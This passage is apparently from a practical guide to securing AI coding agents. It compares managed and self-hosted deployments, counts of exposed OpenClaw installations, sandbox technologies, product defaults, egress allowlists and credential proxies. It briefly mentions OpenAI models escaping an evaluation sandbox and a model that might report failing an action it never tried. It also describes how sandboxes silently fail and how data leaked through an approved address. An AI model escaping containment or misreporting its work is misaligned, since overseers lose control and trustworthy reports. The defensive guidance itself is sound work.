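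The firm can also use the sum to decide which risk to reduce next. If deployment A has a 1% yearly chance of having its source code stolen, that adds 0.01 × $30,000, or $300. With the $100 for staging data, the total is $400, three quarters of it from theft, so more protection for the staging system would gain the firm very little. The firm should count each loss only once. A production login and a saved password for the same database are two routes to one loss, so the firm should estimate the chance that either route leads to it.

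### When many firms fail together

These calculations treat the firm on its own, but a managed platform serves many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. On average, ten agents fail each year, and in about 96 years out of 100 the number is between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 firms instead share one platform that has a 1% yearly chance of failing for everyone, the average is still ten firms affected per year. But in about 99 years out of 100 no firm is affected, and in the remaining year all 1,000 are.

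Each firm's own chance is 1% in both cases, but the help available afterwards differs because 1,000 customers would be calling the same support team on the same day. Some of the firm's suppliers might be among them. The firm would also lose all its agents on that platform at once, so a second agent there could not serve as a backup for the first.

Self-hosting does not make failures fully independent either, since many operators run the same software. Suppose half of each firm's 1% annual risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a flaw that all the installations share. The expected number of failures is still about ten a year, but about five firms fail in an ordinary year, and all the firms fail together about once every 200 years.

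Real shared flaws follow a less regular pattern, because operators install fixes at different times. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed three serious vulnerabilities on 29 January 2026, yet most of the installations that SecurityScorecard found in February were still running older versions. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no way to patch all its installations centrally. In older software, delays like this can last many months. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that, in scans by the company Censys, 5–9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, which many firms use to build software, upgraded each month. The rate hardly changed after a vulnerability disclosure. If a constant share of the remaining servers upgraded every month, half would still be on the old version after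 roughly seven to fourteen months.

On a managed platform, a flaw in the provider's part exposes every customer at once, but one repair can protect them all. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a failure of a managed agent platform that harmed several customers. The closest case involves Cowork, which runs on users' computers behind boundaries that Anthropic built. An outside party reported that files could leave through Cowork's egress proxy, the component that enforces its allowlist. Anthropic then added a check that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token. The flaw was in a shared design, so it presumably affected many installations, but Anthropic does not report that any customer lost data.

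Anthropic concluded from this case that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was one it had written itself. Customers of a managed platform all rely on parts written by the provider and usually cannot inspect them. The lack of a documented failure is also weak reassurance, because these services are new and the provider holds most of the evidence.

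### Scans for exposed OpenClaw installations

Self-hosted agents leave more public evidence, because anyone can scan the internet for their control panels. The best-studied case is OpenClaw, which changed its name twice in January 2026. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for web pages with either of the older names in the title. Cruz's team at Bitsight probed OpenClaw's usual port every day for almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard searched by title and then by the small icon that a browser shows for a page (SiliconANGLE, 9 February 2026). Its running count of exposed instances had passed 135,000 when The Register published *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

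Two later figures come from other people's searches of Censys data. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks ran one search during an interview with VentureBeat, and CyberDesserts reported the other in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with an older product name in the title | 21,639 |
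| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | Distinct installations over the whole period | Over 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Title matches | 24,034 |
| Early February, later in the same study | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Icon matches | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in The Register | Running total | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | Live search of Censys data | Almost 500,000 |
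| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Hosts that Censys identified as OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys, in Help Net Security | Exposed control panels | 85,478 |

The counts vary partly because OpenClaw was spreading quickly and partly because each group counted different things. Bitsight's total includes installations that were online for a day and then disappeared. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, and only 23,505 of them showed an active control panel. Every method also misses installations that operators put behind a private tunnel.

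The largest gap, a factor of about eight, is between the two searches of Censys data in late March. CyberDesserts published its exact query and the result for each port, so others can check the lower figure. The higher figure, which *ASTELD*, a 2026 paper on classifying agents, repeats, deserves less weight because it came from a live search in an interview.

It is also unclear whether exposure has fallen. CyberDesserts reported a drop of about 53% since February, but it compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with its own search of Censys data, and a week later Censys counted 85,478. Figures from a single company can also change. Cybersecurity Dive, citing a preview of Censys's annual report, reported 183,000 exposed addresses for all AI-related software in October 2025, while the final report gave 164,088. The final report put the July 2026 figure at 267,915, a rise of 63%. For OpenClaw alone,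 ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) mentions over 54,000 exposed control panels, which could mean a fall since April. However, it is an AI-generated summary of an Axios article on the Censys report, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

An exposed installation has not necessarily been compromised. Censys found that most of the installations it saw still required a token for access. SecurityScorecard matched 549 of its 40,214 installations, about 1.4%, with earlier breach activity. These matches do not show that OpenClaw caused the breaches, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* treats them as a sign that attackers were already getting in. The share of vulnerable installations is also uncertain. SecurityScorecard's article gives 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE give 63% for the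 same research.

People are looking for these agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded 52 requests for files related to AI tools between 10 March and 13 April. This count does not measure how often anyone succeeded.

Accounts conflict on why so many installations are exposed. SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting that accepts connections from any network, whereas Censys wrote that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default. Cruz describes a set-up process that asks the user to choose, and thinks many people pick the less protected option because they want to reach their assistant from anywhere. If he is right, a safer default would help only until users wanted remote access.

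A scan also reveals little about how much damage an agent could do. CyberDesserts notes that an operator who closes the port drops out of the count, but the agent keeps all its permissions and may share a machine with a production database. The laptop in deployment C might never appear in a scan, although its agent has the widest access of the three, so the firm needs the inventory even if a scan finds nothing.

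### Which kind of agent fails more often

No published study appears to compare the incident rates of managed and self-hosted agents. A fair comparison would need the number of agents of each kind, a common definition of an incident, and agents with similar tasks and access. The scans provide none of these. They count only visible installations, and a customer's agent on a managed platform has no control panel of its own for a scanner to find.

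The closest research covers the kinds of weakness people report. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email*, a 2026 study of OpenClaw, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 521 instances of weaknesses listed in a standard catalogue. Problems with access, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, followed by exposure at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. These shares cannot show how often self-hosted agents fail, because the study had no comparison group of managed agents and no count of the agents in use. They suggest that access is a sensible place for an operator to start.

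The firm can still calculate how large a difference in failure rates would change its decision. Using the earlier figures, a self-hosted agent limited to staging data would have to fail 80 times as often as a managed agent with production access to do as much damage on average. If both agents would have the same access, the firm has no published failure rates to compare, so it has to decide from its table of who patches and monitors each part.

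## Isolating the code an agent runs

A firm can revoke an agent's logins, but the agent can reach some data without one. In deployment C, customer documents and saved passwords are on the same disk as the repository, and any program the developer starts can normally read them. Only an enforced boundary will stop the agent's commands from accessing them.

A program needs the operating system's kernel for nearly everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data. It makes each request through a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses. The common isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and how much of the host (the machine underneath the sandbox) that kernel can reach.

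### How each barrier works

Suppose the build-repair agent runs the test suite, and one of the tests tries to read a password file in the developer's home folder.

With an operating-system sandbox, the harness gives the kernel a set of rules before the command starts. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, a small tool called bubblewrap restricts the command's view of files, processes and the network, and a kernel feature called seccomp limits the system calls it can make. When the test tries to read the password file, the host's kernel blocks it if the rules cover that file. Any program the command starts inherits the same rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which documents the local version of Codex, gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. The command starts almost at once and uses the tools already on the laptop.

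A container has its own file system, which software such as Docker builds from an image. The kernel doesn't need to refuse the request for the password file, because the file isn't in the container unless somebody has mounted its folder, meaning made it visible there. A container also has its own process list and network connection, and the operator can cap its memory and processor time. But the host's kernel still handles every system call, so a flaw in it could expose the host. Somebody also has to put the right tools in the image and rebuild it when the tools need patches.

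gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host's kernel. It intercepts the system calls and answers most of them itself, so the agent's code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. The extra step slows programs that make many system calls, and software that relies on unusual kernel features may not run at all. A large build that opens thousands of small files is a poor match for it.

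A microVM has its own kernel. The test's request for the password file goes to this guest kernel, which can access only the files inside the virtual machine. Code that took over the guest kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host. MicroVMs can start in under a second because they have few virtual devices, but they need a processor that supports virtualization, and each one needs its own memory.

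This separation helps when a build itself uses Docker. The University of Cambridge's guidebook says that Docker's microVM sandboxes contain their own copy of the Docker daemon, the background program that builds and runs containers. An agent can therefore build containers without seeing those on the host. With an ordinary container, operators sometimes give the agent access to the host's daemon instead, which removes much of the isolation. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns against this.

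A full virtual machine separates code from the host in the same way but imitates a more complete computer, so it can run almost any operating system and software. It also starts more slowly, uses more memory and has more virtual hardware that might have flaws.

| Barrier | Kernel that answers the command | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host's | Kernel, installed tools, any files the rules leave readable | Little delay, but rules differ between operating systems |
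| Container | Host's | Kernel, mounted folders | Building and patching images |
| gVisor | Mostly gVisor | Limited use of the kernel, mounted folders | Slower file-heavy work, some incompatible software |
| MicroVM | Its own | Hypervisor, hardware, mounted folders | Memory, need for virtualization support |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Hypervisor, hardware, mounted folders | Slower start, more memory |

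None of these barriers protects a folder that the operator mounts with write permission. An agent in even the strongest virtual machine can delete every file in that folder. Mounted folders can also contain links to other places on the disk, so the software has to find out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow access. Anthropic says this step is easy to get wrong, and OpenClaw repeats its access check after following the links.

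At Anthropic, which has skilled staff to configure everything, the established isolation software held and a home-made proxy failed. That suggests that a small firm of 40 people should worry first about what it mounts in the sandbox and whether the sandbox is running at all. The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters more if the host holds something valuable, because then a kernel flaw would do more damage than ruining one build.

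### What the products do by default

Codex has different defaults in the cloud and on a developer's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex cloud runs each task in two phases, in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, scripts can use the network to install libraries and can read any secrets the operator has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the operator has turned on internet access. Working offline suits a build that needs only the installed libraries, but the agent cannot download a newer library if a repair requires one.

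The local Codex client uses an operating-system sandbox. By default, commands can write only in the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders) and have no network access. Codex recommends this mode for folders under version control, where a developer can undo bad edits, and read-only access for other folders. The defaults restrict writing far more than reading. OpenAI offers a separate rule that makes local secrets unreadable, but the developer in deployment C would have to set it up herself.

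Anthropic uses a different barrier in each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the barrier mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. Claude Code began without a sandbox and asked the developer before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the workspace and denies network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% with the sandbox.

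Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can access the folder the user selected and little else on the host. Anthropic chose the heavier barrier because it could not expect office workers to judge shell commands. Developers can often judge them, so Claude Code relies more on its users' judgment. This reasoning applies poorly to the build-repair agent, which is a developer's tool but may run overnight with nobody watching and reads text from strangers.

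OpenClaw had the loosest default in July 2026, with its sandbox off unless the operator enabled it, in keeping with the maintainers' assumption of a single trusted operator. Once enabled, the sandbox has one of the strictest default configurations. It normally uses a Docker container with no network, read-only system files and none of the special rights that Linux can grant to a process. The agent gets a separate workspace instead of its usual one, and OpenClaw blocks mounts of system folders and the places where passwords and keys are commonly stored. According to its documentation, the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but does limit the damage from a model's mistakes.

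OpenClaw's "non-main" setting, which is easy to misread, sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the agent's main session on the host. A developer who wants a build repair in her main session to run in a sandbox needs the setting "all" instead.

The strict defaults also interfere with real work. Package installations fail without a network, and the standard image lacks Node, which many web projects need to build. An operator in a hurry could restore network access and write permission, removing most of the protection. Building an image with the project's tools in advance is safer and achieves much the same as the setup phase in Codex cloud.

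### Where the harness sits

A sandbox can hold both the harness and the commands it runs, or only the commands. Anthropic has tried both designs with Cowork. In the first, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. No program outside it had the authority to grant a command an exception, so neither a manipulated model nor a tired user could get one.

Under this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent and no help in finding the fault. Anthropic moved the harness out to the host and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond after a crash. It says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for shell commands, but Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with software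 on the host. Those servers now have whatever rights the host gives them, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which servers to allow.

Keeping the harness outside the sandbox also keeps its model credentials away from the commands the agent runs. Developers lose this protection when they run Codex with full access inside a development container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then take anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this set-up only for trusted repositories.

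The harness can also act on untrusted material. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it reads and acts on a project's settings only after the user agrees. A sandbox for the agent's commands would not have been enough, because the code ran before the agent started work.

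A harness on the host is riskier if it can run commands outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead it to run a command without them. OpenClaw's "elevated" execution similarly runs commands on the host for authorised senders. Codex lets users write rules that allow particular commands to run outside its sandbox.

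These exceptions exist because some tools do not work inside a sandbox, and OpenAI argues that a narrow rule is often better than opening up the whole boundary. This is sound advice for a command with a fixed effect, such as one that prints a server's status. It works badly for a build or test command, whose effect depends on project files that the agent can edit. A rule that allows "run the tests" outside the sandbox therefore allows nearly anything the agent writes to run there too. For the build-repair agent, the firm should turn such exceptions off and make the tests work inside the sandbox.

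### Code that leaves the sandbox

Even without an exception, the agent's work eventually leaves the sandbox, because its job is to change code that other machines will run. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that several attacks on coding agents did not breach the sandbox. Instead, the agent changed files or settings inside it, and a trusted program outside with greater rights later used them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw.

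Codex guards against part of this problem by making the folders that hold Git's data and Codex's own settings read-only, even though they lie inside the workspace. It can't do the same for the source code, because the agent has to edit it.

The firm must consider everywhere the agent's changes will run. A developer might fetch the repair and test it on her laptop, outside any sandbox. The normal build server might run it with access to the keys for publishing releases. The staging system will run it. The firm can have somebody read the changes before they run on any of these machines, or it can keep production keys and customer data off machines that run unreviewed code. Only the second option is possible for an agent that deploys to staging overnight, so the staging system needs its own isolation.

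### When the sandbox is missing

GitLab, which sells software for hosting and building code, shows how an operator can wrongly believe that a sandbox is in place. Its agents can run automated jobs, called flows, on machines called runners. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, these flows use the open-source sandbox software that Anthropic wrote for Claude Code. GitLab applies the sandbox automatically if the container image includes a suitable version of the software and the job has the rights needed to create the sandbox.

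If either condition fails, GitLab by default runs the flow without a sandbox and puts a warning in the job log. The network rules also stop applying, so the flow can contact anything the runner can, even if an administrator has listed permitted addresses in GitLab's settings. GitLab says this default keeps flows working while the warning alerts the customer. But people rarely read the log of a job that succeeded, so if the build-repair agent fixed the build overnight, its unprotected run would probably go unnoticed.

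In June 2026, GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* described flows as running with full isolation, so someone who read only that page would have had no reason to look for the warning. The page's comparison of security controls showed no sandbox for agents in code editors and on the command line. GitLab's newer documentation mentions a local sandbox for agents on users' computers.

On 19 November 2026, GitLab 19.6 added an option for paying customers that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable, according to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Gitlab Release Notes* (2026). An administrator must turn it on or, on GitLab's own service, the owner of the top-level group. Individual projects cannot turn it off in their configuration files.

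GitLab documents a gap in this option, which checks only that the job has a sandbox command with the expected name. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command is, so GitLab does not guarantee isolation in those projects. GitLab also warns that the setup script runs outside the sandbox, with access tokens belonging to the person who started the flow. Anyone who can edit that script can influence what runs under a colleague's identity. A firm that uses these flows should require review of every change to the script and limit what the runner can reach with a firewall outside the job, as GitLab recommends.

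Other products handle a missing sandbox in various ways. In a forum thread titled *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, describe seeing a message. A reply calls it a known issue and says that users can still approve commands, though without full isolation. Codex shows a warning at startup if its Linux sandbox lacks a component. OpenClaw stops with an error if the standard container image is missing, rather than substituting another image.

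An agent that works unattended does better to stop than to continue without a sandbox. A failed job delays the firm by a few hours, and somebody will investigate because the build is still broken, whereas nobody has a reason to investigate if the agent continues.

### A short test for operators

An operator can find most missing or misconfigured sandboxes in about fifteen minutes. The test needs a file with a fake password in the home folder and a harmless web page that is not on the allowlist. The operator first tries the steps below in an ordinary shell on the host, where they should all succeed. Without this comparison, a failed connection inside the sandbox might only mean the web page was down.

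The operator then asks the agent to run the same commands through its usual tools.

| Action | Expected result inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Create a file in the repository folder | Succeeds |
| Create a file in the home folder | Fails, or the file appears only inside the sandbox |
| Read the invented password | Fails, if the rules are meant to hide that folder |
| Open the web page | Fails |
| List running programs | In a container or virtual machine, shows only programs inside it |
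| List the host's containers | Fails |

The first step's success shows that the agent is actually running commands. For the other steps, the operator should check the tool output and the host's disk, since a model might report that an action failed without trying it. The result of the third step is often surprising on a laptop, because local coding agents usually allow reading outside the project by default.

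Several products have commands that help explain a wrong result. Codex can run any single command in its sandbox and, on macOS, log what the sandbox denied. In OpenClaw, "openclaw sandbox explain" prints the current mode, the mounted folders and the tools the agent may use. GitLab's documentation suggests running "srt ls" in a custom image to check whether the sandbox software works there. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is a separate tool for testing AI sandboxes. These commands should supplement the test through the agent, because a setting that looks right is weaker evidence than a blocked action.

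Another check covers the problem GitLab's customers had. On a spare machine, the operator makes the sandbox unavailable, for instance by stopping Docker, and gives the agent a harmless task. If the task still runs, the operator has to find the setting that makes the agent refuse to run without the sandbox or, if there is none, put the whole agent in a virtual machine. The firm should repeat the full test after each update of the harness, the image or the operating system. Passing does not show that the barrier would withstand a skilled attacker who exploits an unknown kernel flaw, and a small firm cannot realistically test for that.

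### A proposed scale of sandbox strength

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for anything from an unenforced convention to a separate computer. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project published in March 2026, tries to make their claims comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, limits on resources (such as memory), files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the levels. The examples here apply them to the customer documents on the developer's laptop.

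| Score | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agent can open the documents |
| 1 | A convention that the process can ignore | A setting asks tools to stay in the repository folder |
| 2 | Software that the process cannot bypass from inside, though an operator can change it | A separate program checks each request for a file |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the limit applies | The rules of an operating-system sandbox hide the folder |
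| 4 | The structure of the sandbox, which does not contain the resource | A virtual machine holds only the repository |

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine the control is. The levels, according to georgebuilds, are no control, an on/off switch, a list of what to allow or block, and separate policies for each resource. The taxonomy also records which systems a product runs on and links the layers to seven kinds of threat. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2, so a sandbox that scores 4 for files and 0 for credentials fails.

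The evidence behind the published scores is thin. The project had scored 26 products, but according to TechRadar's columnist, almost all the scores came from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project marks unverified scores and supplies a probe for checking a real sandbox, and community review continues. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's instructions for AI agents, directs a language model to evaluate any new or existing product in the same way. This could produce many more scores quickly, but a score that a model takes from a vendor's manual is no better tested than one a person takes from it.

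The columnist applied the scale to the environment that OpenAI models escaped during an evaluation, reaching the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He could score only part of it because OpenAI had described the isolation of the running code as strong without naming the technology, and its account did not cover file limits. He scored the network layer 2 and the credentials 0 or 1, based on published accounts. The exercise produced a useful list of questions for OpenAI, but it did not test whether environments with higher scores have fewer escapes. No published study appears to have tested this.

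The scale is also better at describing a product than a particular installation of it. GitLab's sandbox might score 3 for files when it runs, but would score 0 when it silently fails to run. A kernel rule is irreversible for the command it covers, but the rule helps little if the harness can start the next command without it. The taxonomy advises customers to combine products and take the highest score in each layer, which overstates the protection if part of the agent bypasses the stronger product. For instance, a local MCP server on the host gets no protection from Cowork's virtual machine. An auditor can use the seven layers as a checklist and the levels as a common vocabulary, but should record a score only after testing the firm's own set-up.

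### Choosing a sandbox for the three deployments

In deployment A the firm can't inspect the host underneath the provider's sandbox, but it can run the short test in a session and confirm that the agent can access only the repository and the tools it needs. The firm should also start a new session for each repair, so that anything a malicious issue leaves in the files doesn't affect the next repair.

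The firm has more to decide in Deployment B. Since the agent's shell has all the worker's rights, the worker should never run directly on a machine used for other work. The firm should give it a dedicated machine, or at least its own virtual machine, with no backups, administrator's keys or other data, and run each session there in a fresh container or microVM. An attacker who escapes the container then gains much less, provided that the firewall also isolates that machine from the rest of the office network.

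The virtual machine is the stronger barrier, and its start-up time matters little for this job. If ten builds fail on a busy day and a virtual machine takes 30 seconds to start, the firm waits five minutes in total for repairs that may each take much longer. The main expense is the staff time needed to maintain the images and the virtual machine software. A firm with nobody to do that would do better with a plain container on a dedicated machine that it keeps patched, or with deployment A.

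In deployment C, the outcome depends on which harness the developer installed and whether she changed its defaults. Codex has a sandbox on by default, while OpenClaw does not. Even with the sandbox on, the usual rules let the agent read her customer documents and many saved passwords. Blocking the network makes it harder for a command to send them elsewhere, but anything the agent reads still goes to the model's provider.

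She can fix this by running the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop, with a copy of the repository and none of her other files. By the earlier estimates, the worst loss through files then falls from $90,000 to $30,000. The $400,000 loss through saved passwords disappears only if she doesn't sign in to production inside the virtual machine or copy her keys into it. The agent still needs at least one credential to send the repair to the repository and the staging system.

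## Limiting network access and credentials

A sandbox protects the machine an agent runs on, but the agent can still do damage on the machines it contacts. If the build-repair agent holds a token that can delete branches (separate lines of work in a repository), it can erase months of work however strong its virtual machine is, because the deletion happens on the code host's computers. It can also send anything it has read to any address it can reach. So the firm has to decide which addresses the agent may contact and what each credential lets it do there.

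### How an egress allowlist works

An egress allowlist lets the sandbox contact only the addresses somebody has added to it, whereas a blocklist stops only destinations already known to be bad. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes two modes for the fully managed service. In "limited" mode the sandbox can reach only listed hosts, and in "unrestricted" mode it can reach the whole internet except for hosts on a general safety blocklist. Anthropic recommends limited mode unless the agent needs sites that nobody can list in advance. When Pluto Security tested the service, all its attempts to get past the network controls failed, but the default mode was unrestricted, so the firm using the service should set the mode itself.

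When an agent's build requests a library from registry.npmjs.org, the main JavaScript registry, the local version of Codex checks that name against the operator's rules, provided its network proxy is on. If one rule allows a host and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. Codex also looks up the name's IP address and blocks the request if the lookup fails or the address belongs to the laptop itself or a private network, even if a rule allows the name. OpenAI calls this lookup a best-effort check because the name can point to a different address by the time the connection opens. If attackers might control the name lookups, OpenAI advises adding a second control at a lower layer of the network.

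The same entry can mean different things in different products. In Anthropic's cloud sandboxes, "example.com" covers only that exact host, while in the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent it also covers subdomains. Anyone who copies a list from one product to another should first check how each handles subdomains.

The firm can use refused requests to build its list of allowed addresses. It can start with an empty list, run a few ordinary repairs and add only the addresses they needed. Anthropic's sandbox returns an error that names the blocked host, and GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed change, with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The firm should run these repairs on issues that its own staff wrote, because an agent following a stranger's hidden instructions will also produce refusals, and a hurried administrator might approve those addresses with the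 rest.

A check works only on traffic that passes through it. GitHub's firewall covers commands that the agent starts in its shell, but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack might get past it.

### Who maintains the list

In deployment A the firm lists the hosts it wants to allow, but others can add hosts too. One setting opens access to a list of common package registries and code hosts, which Anthropic maintains and can change. The list had 36 addresses in November 2026 and includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account. According to Pluto Security, the sandbox may also reach some Anthropic infrastructure that the firm never listed.

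OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar preset for Codex cloud. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, reported that it had 71 entries in June 2025. Besides package registries, it includes google.com and azure.com. Presets like these save developers hours of dealing with failed builds, but they allow far more domains than one project needs, and they can grow without anyone at the firm deciding to allow more domains.

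In deployment B, the allowlist is whatever the firm's firewall enforces. That firewall does not cover Claude's web search and web fetch tools, because their requests come from Anthropic's servers. In a cloud sandbox with limited network access, the allowlist also applies to these tools, but Anthropic says a self-hosted environment does not limit them. The firm has to restrict them separately in the agent's tool settings or turn them off.

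In deployment C, the developer maintains the list, if she has one. Codex blocks network access for commands by default, which is safe. If she turns it on so that a build can download a library, commands get unrestricted access unless she also turns on the proxy that applies the rules. OpenAI documents this clearly, but a developer who only wants one download to work may change just the first setting.

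A company can control network access centrally instead of leaving the choice to each developer. OpenAI (2026) says that when its own staff use Codex, it allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators enforce these requirements, and users cannot override them. This requires someone to manage the developers' laptops, and many firms of 40 people have no one in that role.

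### What an approved address allows

The flaw in Cowork's egress proxy shows how a correct allowlist can still let data out. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so the API's address was on the list. But the API also stores files for every Anthropic customer, and the proxy checked only where a request was going. Approving the address therefore also allowed file uploads to other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, data left in the reported case even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

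Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because each entry permits every function the address offers. The fix is a new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own token. It also refuses requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests.

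An operator can rarely add a check like that to somebody else's service. Some products offer narrower rules than a bare address, but these also have gaps. OpenAI lets Codex cloud users restrict the agent to read requests, which blocks ordinary uploads. However, a read request can still carry information in the address it asks for, and Anthropic notes that fetching an address changes data on some sites. GitHub accepts rules for part of a site, so a firm could approve only one project's folder on a package server. Such rules best suit a server that the firm shares with strangers, but Anthropic's cloud sandboxes accept only host names.

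OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that Red Hat helps maintain, can apply network rules to specific programs. For example, it could let the agent's own software reach GitHub's API while blocking a general download tool from the same address. Such rules probably help less during a build, when one approved program, such as the Python interpreter, runs whatever scripts the project contains.

### One request through a credential proxy

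Suppose the build-repair agent needs to read an issue through GitHub's API, which requires a token. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, according to its documentation, the firm stores the token in a vault under the name GITHUB_TOKEN and lists api.github.com as the only host that may receive it. When a session starts, the sandbox gets a variable with that name, containing a placeholder instead of the token.

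The agent writes a command that puts the variable into its request, just as it would with a real token. Outside the sandbox, the credential proxy finds the host on the token's list of allowed hosts and replaces the placeholder with the token. GitHub receives an authenticated request and returns the issue. If the agent prints the variable, or follows a stranger's instructions to send it somewhere, it exposes only the placeholder.

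The agent can connect only to hosts on the sandbox's allowlist, and the token can be sent only to those that are also on its own list. The agent can download a library from a registry, for example, without the registry receiving the GitHub token. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, adding a stored credential also widens the sandbox's allowlist, because Anthropic lets the session reach that credential's hosts even if the network setting would otherwise block them.

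A credential proxy prevents theft of the token but not its misuse, because it attaches the token to any request for an approved host, including one that a hidden instruction caused. The agent can therefore delete branches if the token permits it.

The proxy also doesn't work for a secret that the agent's code needs for a calculation, such as signing a request. OpenAI suggests keeping such a secret in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs only that operation. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel the token at GitHub or stop a running session, so after a suspected leak somebody has to cancel the token and stop the session separately.

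### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Codex cloud can avoid the problem because it removes secrets after setup, so no proxy has to be trusted with them while the agent works. But this protects only what the operator has labelled a secret. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary environment variables stay available for the whole task. The operator should also check that its setup script doesn't copy a secret into a file, where it could remain after Codex removes the original.

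An agent without credentials also can't deliver its work itself. Codex shows the finished changes to the user, who can open a pull request (a proposal to merge them into the main code). That works well for a repair that a developer will read in the morning, but not for an agent that has to deploy to staging overnight.

### Anthropic's vault

When a managed agent needs credentials, Anthropic's vault uses placeholders, much as OpenAI's does. Replacing a key is easier with Anthropic, which says running sessions use the new value on their next call, while OpenAI requires a new session. Nobody can read a stored secret back through the API.

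For a small firm, the vault's limits matter more than its encryption. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace (a customer's subdivision of its account) can use the credentials stored there. A colleague experimenting with another agent could give that agent the staging token by mistake. Giving the build-repair agent its own workspace prevents this. Anthropic also doesn't test a credential when the customer stores it. A wrong token causes an error during the session, but the session continues, so the agent could work all night on a repair it can't deliver.

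The customer can restrict a secret to up to 16 host entries. Without that restriction, Anthropic says, only the network policy limits where the secret can go. In unrestricted mode, that policy lets the secret go almost anywhere.

### Tunnels into a private network

Some services that an agent needs, perhaps including the firm's staging system, aren't on the public internet. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a research preview of MCP tunnels, which connect a managed agent to MCP servers inside a private network. The operator runs a small gateway in that network, which opens one outgoing connection to carry the agent's tool calls. The firm therefore doesn't have to give staging a public address or let incoming traffic through its firewall.

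A tunnel keeps outsiders from reaching a service but doesn't restrict what the agent does once it is connected. If the tool at the far end accepts any database query, the agent can run any query. For the build-repair agent, the firm should put a tool there that can only deploy a named branch to staging.

### An agent with its user's logins

In deployment C, none of these protections exists unless the developer sets it up. Her agent sends changes to the repository using the login saved on her laptop, so it can change any repository she can and delete anything she can. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this type insecure by default, because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in one loop. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, but the problem with access is clear without them, because her permissions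 cover her whole job and the agent has only one task.

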